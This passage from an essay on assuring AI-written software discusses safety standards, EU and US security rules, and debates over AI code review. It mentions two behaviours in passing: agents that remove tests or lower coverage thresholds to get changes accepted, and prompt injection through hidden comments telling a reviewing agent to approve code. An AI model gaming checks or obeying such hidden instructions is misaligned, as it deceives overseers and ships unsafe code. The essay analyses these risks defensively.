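
The link with displacement is clearer in the car industry's standard, ISO 26262. Companies must assess whether a faulty tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely they are to notice. If other measures would very probably reveal the tool's mistakes, the tool needs no qualification. If they probably wouldn't, the standard calls for evidence such as validation of the tool, with more demanding methods for the most safety-critical software.

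Imagine a carmaker that runs an AI reviewer alongside a sound static analyzer and thorough tests. The carmaker can argue that the reviewer's misses matter little because the other methods would catch them. If it drops the analyzer to save money, that argument weakens, and the carmaker may have to qualify the reviewer, which is hard to do. In regulated industries, replacing a rigorous method with AI review can therefore cost more than keeping it.

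The aviation standard DO-178C has a gap, however. It requires *independence* for some checks, meaning that someone other than the developer performs them or a tool does the equivalent. The standard dates from 2011 and was not written with the case in mind where one copy of a model writes the code and another reviews it. Two copies might satisfy the wording without providing the separate judgement the requirement was meant to secure.

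### What the law requires

Most software falls outside these safety standards, but general security law is beginning to cover it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most products with software that companies sell in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must give a first warning within 24 hours of learning of one and a fuller report within 72 hours. Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to assess a product's security risks, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, test and review its security regularly, and keep records that show they did.

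The Act doesn't require fuzzing, static analysis, proofs or AI review, and it doesn't treat AI-written code differently from other code. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, though makers of firewalls and some other sensitive products need an outside assessment. A company could therefore replace its static analyzer with an AI reviewer and still comply, if it could defend the choice in its risk assessment.

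The ban on *known* exploitable vulnerabilities could push engineers' time towards working through AI findings and away from harnesses and proofs. A manufacturer with 300 confirmed but unfixed AI findings knows about those flaws, so it will have to deal with the exploitable ones before it sells the product. It can't avoid this duty by not looking for flaws, because the Act also requires regular tests.

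US guidance is looser. In its Secure Software Development Framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tells organisations to decide whether people, tools or both should examine their source code, and to test the running program. That wording is from version 1.1, published in February 2022, and NIST released a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025. In a 2024 supplement about AI, NIST explained that the framework doesn't distinguish AI-written from human-written code because developers should check all code before they use it.

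Until January 2026, federal agencies had to get software suppliers to sign a statement that they followed practices from this framework. The White House budget office then withdrew that requirement and left each agency to decide what assurance it needs. An agency can still ask for proofs or fuzzing results, but no general federal rule requires it to.

### Should agents replace human reviewers?

If the law lets companies choose, they could stop requiring human review. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that they should do so for most changes. He claims that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost, that requiring people to review code written by agents is a dead end, and that the cost of compulsory human review already exceeds its benefit for routine changes.

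Monperrus's most persuasive point is about human review of AI code. An agent can write hundreds of lines that look right but contain a subtle error, and a tired reviewer will struggle to find it. If people approve such changes because the tests pass, their approval adds little. Review also takes a lot of time. Monperrus cites an estimate that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their time on it, which for a team of 20 is the work of two or three people. He also cites research at Microsoft which found that reviewers' comments mostly concern style and small improvements, so a company that ends routine human review may let through fewer extra bugs than it expects.

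The case that agents do better than human reviewers is weaker. Monperrus presents no new experiment and lists a controlled comparison of the two as future work. He also calls agent reviews "deterministic", which the repeated scans of Pillow and other projects contradict. To reduce missed bugs, he proposes running several independent agents and requiring them all to approve, but this helps less if the agents run on related models.

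He acknowledges that AI review also creates a danger with no complete solution. Someone who submits code can hide instructions in a comment or other text, telling the reviewing agent to approve the change. These instructions can't make a proof checker accept a false step, so a company that relies on agents to approve code from strangers needs such tools more.

Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code, and his automatic gate includes test coverage and security scans as well as an agent's review. For the parser, his proposal would remove the person who reads each line but could keep the person who decides which claims matter. This arrangement is defensible if the other evidence is strong, but if the agent's approval is the only evidence, almost every claim in the parser's case fails.

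### Looking for bugs or ruling them out

Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, objects to using one probabilistic system to secure code written by another. The most important flaws often appear only after a long chain of unlikely conditions, and a defender with a limited budget can explore only some of the possible paths. When a search finds nothing, it has therefore often just missed the flaw. An attacker can concentrate on one target for as long as it takes, possibly with a better model.

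Code that has passed an AI review also becomes easier to attack as models improve. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and today's best reviewer finds seven, which the team fixes. If next year's models can find nine of the original ten, attackers can use them to find at least two of the remaining three, even if nobody has changed the program since the fixes. By contrast, if a proof rules out memory errors, a better model can't find one later unless something in the trusted base was wrong.

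Livshits is also sceptical of combining AI with formal methods, because people still have to confirm specifications and settle unclear cases, and developers who rely on AI tend to accept whatever it proposes. He describes Astrogator, which asks the user to confirm a precise statement of what a program should do and then checks the program against it. On 1,260 programs, it verified 83% of the correct ones and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. A developer may have to judge the rest, and may accept them without checking.

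Livshits would rather prevent a model from writing certain flaws. A fixed rule could require a bounds check on every array access, or require the program to clean any text before putting it on a web page. Ordinary language models write code from start to finish, so a tool that checks the code as it is written can't tell whether a missing check will appear later. Livshits therefore sees more promise in diffusion models, which can work on the whole program at once.

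His argument about failed searches is correct, and it applies to fuzzers as much as to AI. His remedy is less convincing, because he doesn't test it, and fixed rules cover only the flaws that people can state in advance. A bounds check would stop the oversized picture from corrupting memory, but the parser could still open a private file unless somebody had thought of a rule against it. Companies can also get some of what he wants without waiting for diffusion models, since a memory-safe language already blocks a whole class of errors whatever model writes the code.

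The paper also dates from February 2026, before the AI-written proofs about zlib, Signal and other software, but those proofs don't remove his worry about people who approve specifications without reading them.

### Stricter checks for riskier code

Practitioners tend to compromise by checking code more thoroughly when a mistake could do more harm. Osmani considers what happens if the code breaks, how long it will last and how many people need to understand it. In his scheme, a change to a configuration file gets an automatic style check and a quick look, while a change to payment code gets every layer of checking, including a review by the person responsible for that system. A person always decides whether to merge, since a company can't hold a model responsible.

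This makes good use of scarce attention, but it depends on sorting changes correctly. Osmani has AI agents sort his incoming pull requests by risk, then spends a few minutes confirming the ones they label safe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are dangerous and an agent flags 90% of them. The other five get only a quick look, and their danger is probably the hardest to see. A fixed rule, such as treating every change to the login or payment code as high-risk, is cruder but doesn't rely on a model to classify each change. A team could use both and review a change more strictly if either method marks it as high-risk.

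Sorting changes by risk also works badly for guarantees, because a sound analysis or a proof covers a whole component, and a harmless-looking change to a shared function can invalidate it. If the team raised the parser's size limit from 100 million to 2 billion pixels in a configuration file, the byte count of the largest images would no longer fit in 32 bits, and any later code that stored it in a 32-bit integer would fail. A team that skipped the analyzer for configuration changes would lose its guarantee without noticing.

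It makes more sense to vary the human effort and run the automatic checks on everything. Osmani comes close to this when he advises teams to keep their fixed checks strict, because a confident explanation can't change their result. He also warns that agents sometimes remove tests or lower coverage requirements to get a change accepted. The agent that writes the code should therefore be unable to change the settings of the tools that check it.

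### When no agent is responsible for the whole

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that agents working as a team can check less than one agent working alone. They used five Claude models, and all the agents in a team ran on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each one sent home, the average cost would be at least $1,445.

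In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent divided it into eight parts and gave each part to a different agent. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 1 to 5 points with the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A team's behaviour on a task therefore can't be predicted from how the model behaves alone or how the team behaves on another task.

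Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it if they discovered this. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. The researchers observed the behaviours instead of assigning them, so this figure doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the difference.

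They then tried different ways of organising the teams. The sepsis results below combine all five models:

| Change to the team | Gain in sepsis cases caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Shared group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) |
| Written safety document from the manager | 15 |
| One agent in charge of the safety of the whole program | 26 |
| Both the document and the agent in charge | 32 |
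| For comparison: one agent does everything | 24 |

The agent in charge of safety could change any file, whoever had written it. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably solve the problem, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole program. Neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety.

The experiment concerned a choice between two goals, not a search for security bugs, used models from only one company, and didn't include static analyzers, fuzzers or proofs. But AI-written software can easily fail in the same way. One agent might write the parser, another its tests, and a third the code that displays the picture. A reviewer might then approve each part while nobody runs the whole website on a hostile file.

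Someone therefore has to take responsibility for the broad claim at the top of an assurance case, as well as the narrower ones beneath it. An agent can do much of that work if it has a written statement of what safety means and the authority to change any part of the program. A person still has to approve the statement and answer for the decision to release the program. The fixed tools also help, because a fuzzer that runs on every build tests the program even if each agent assumes another has already done so.
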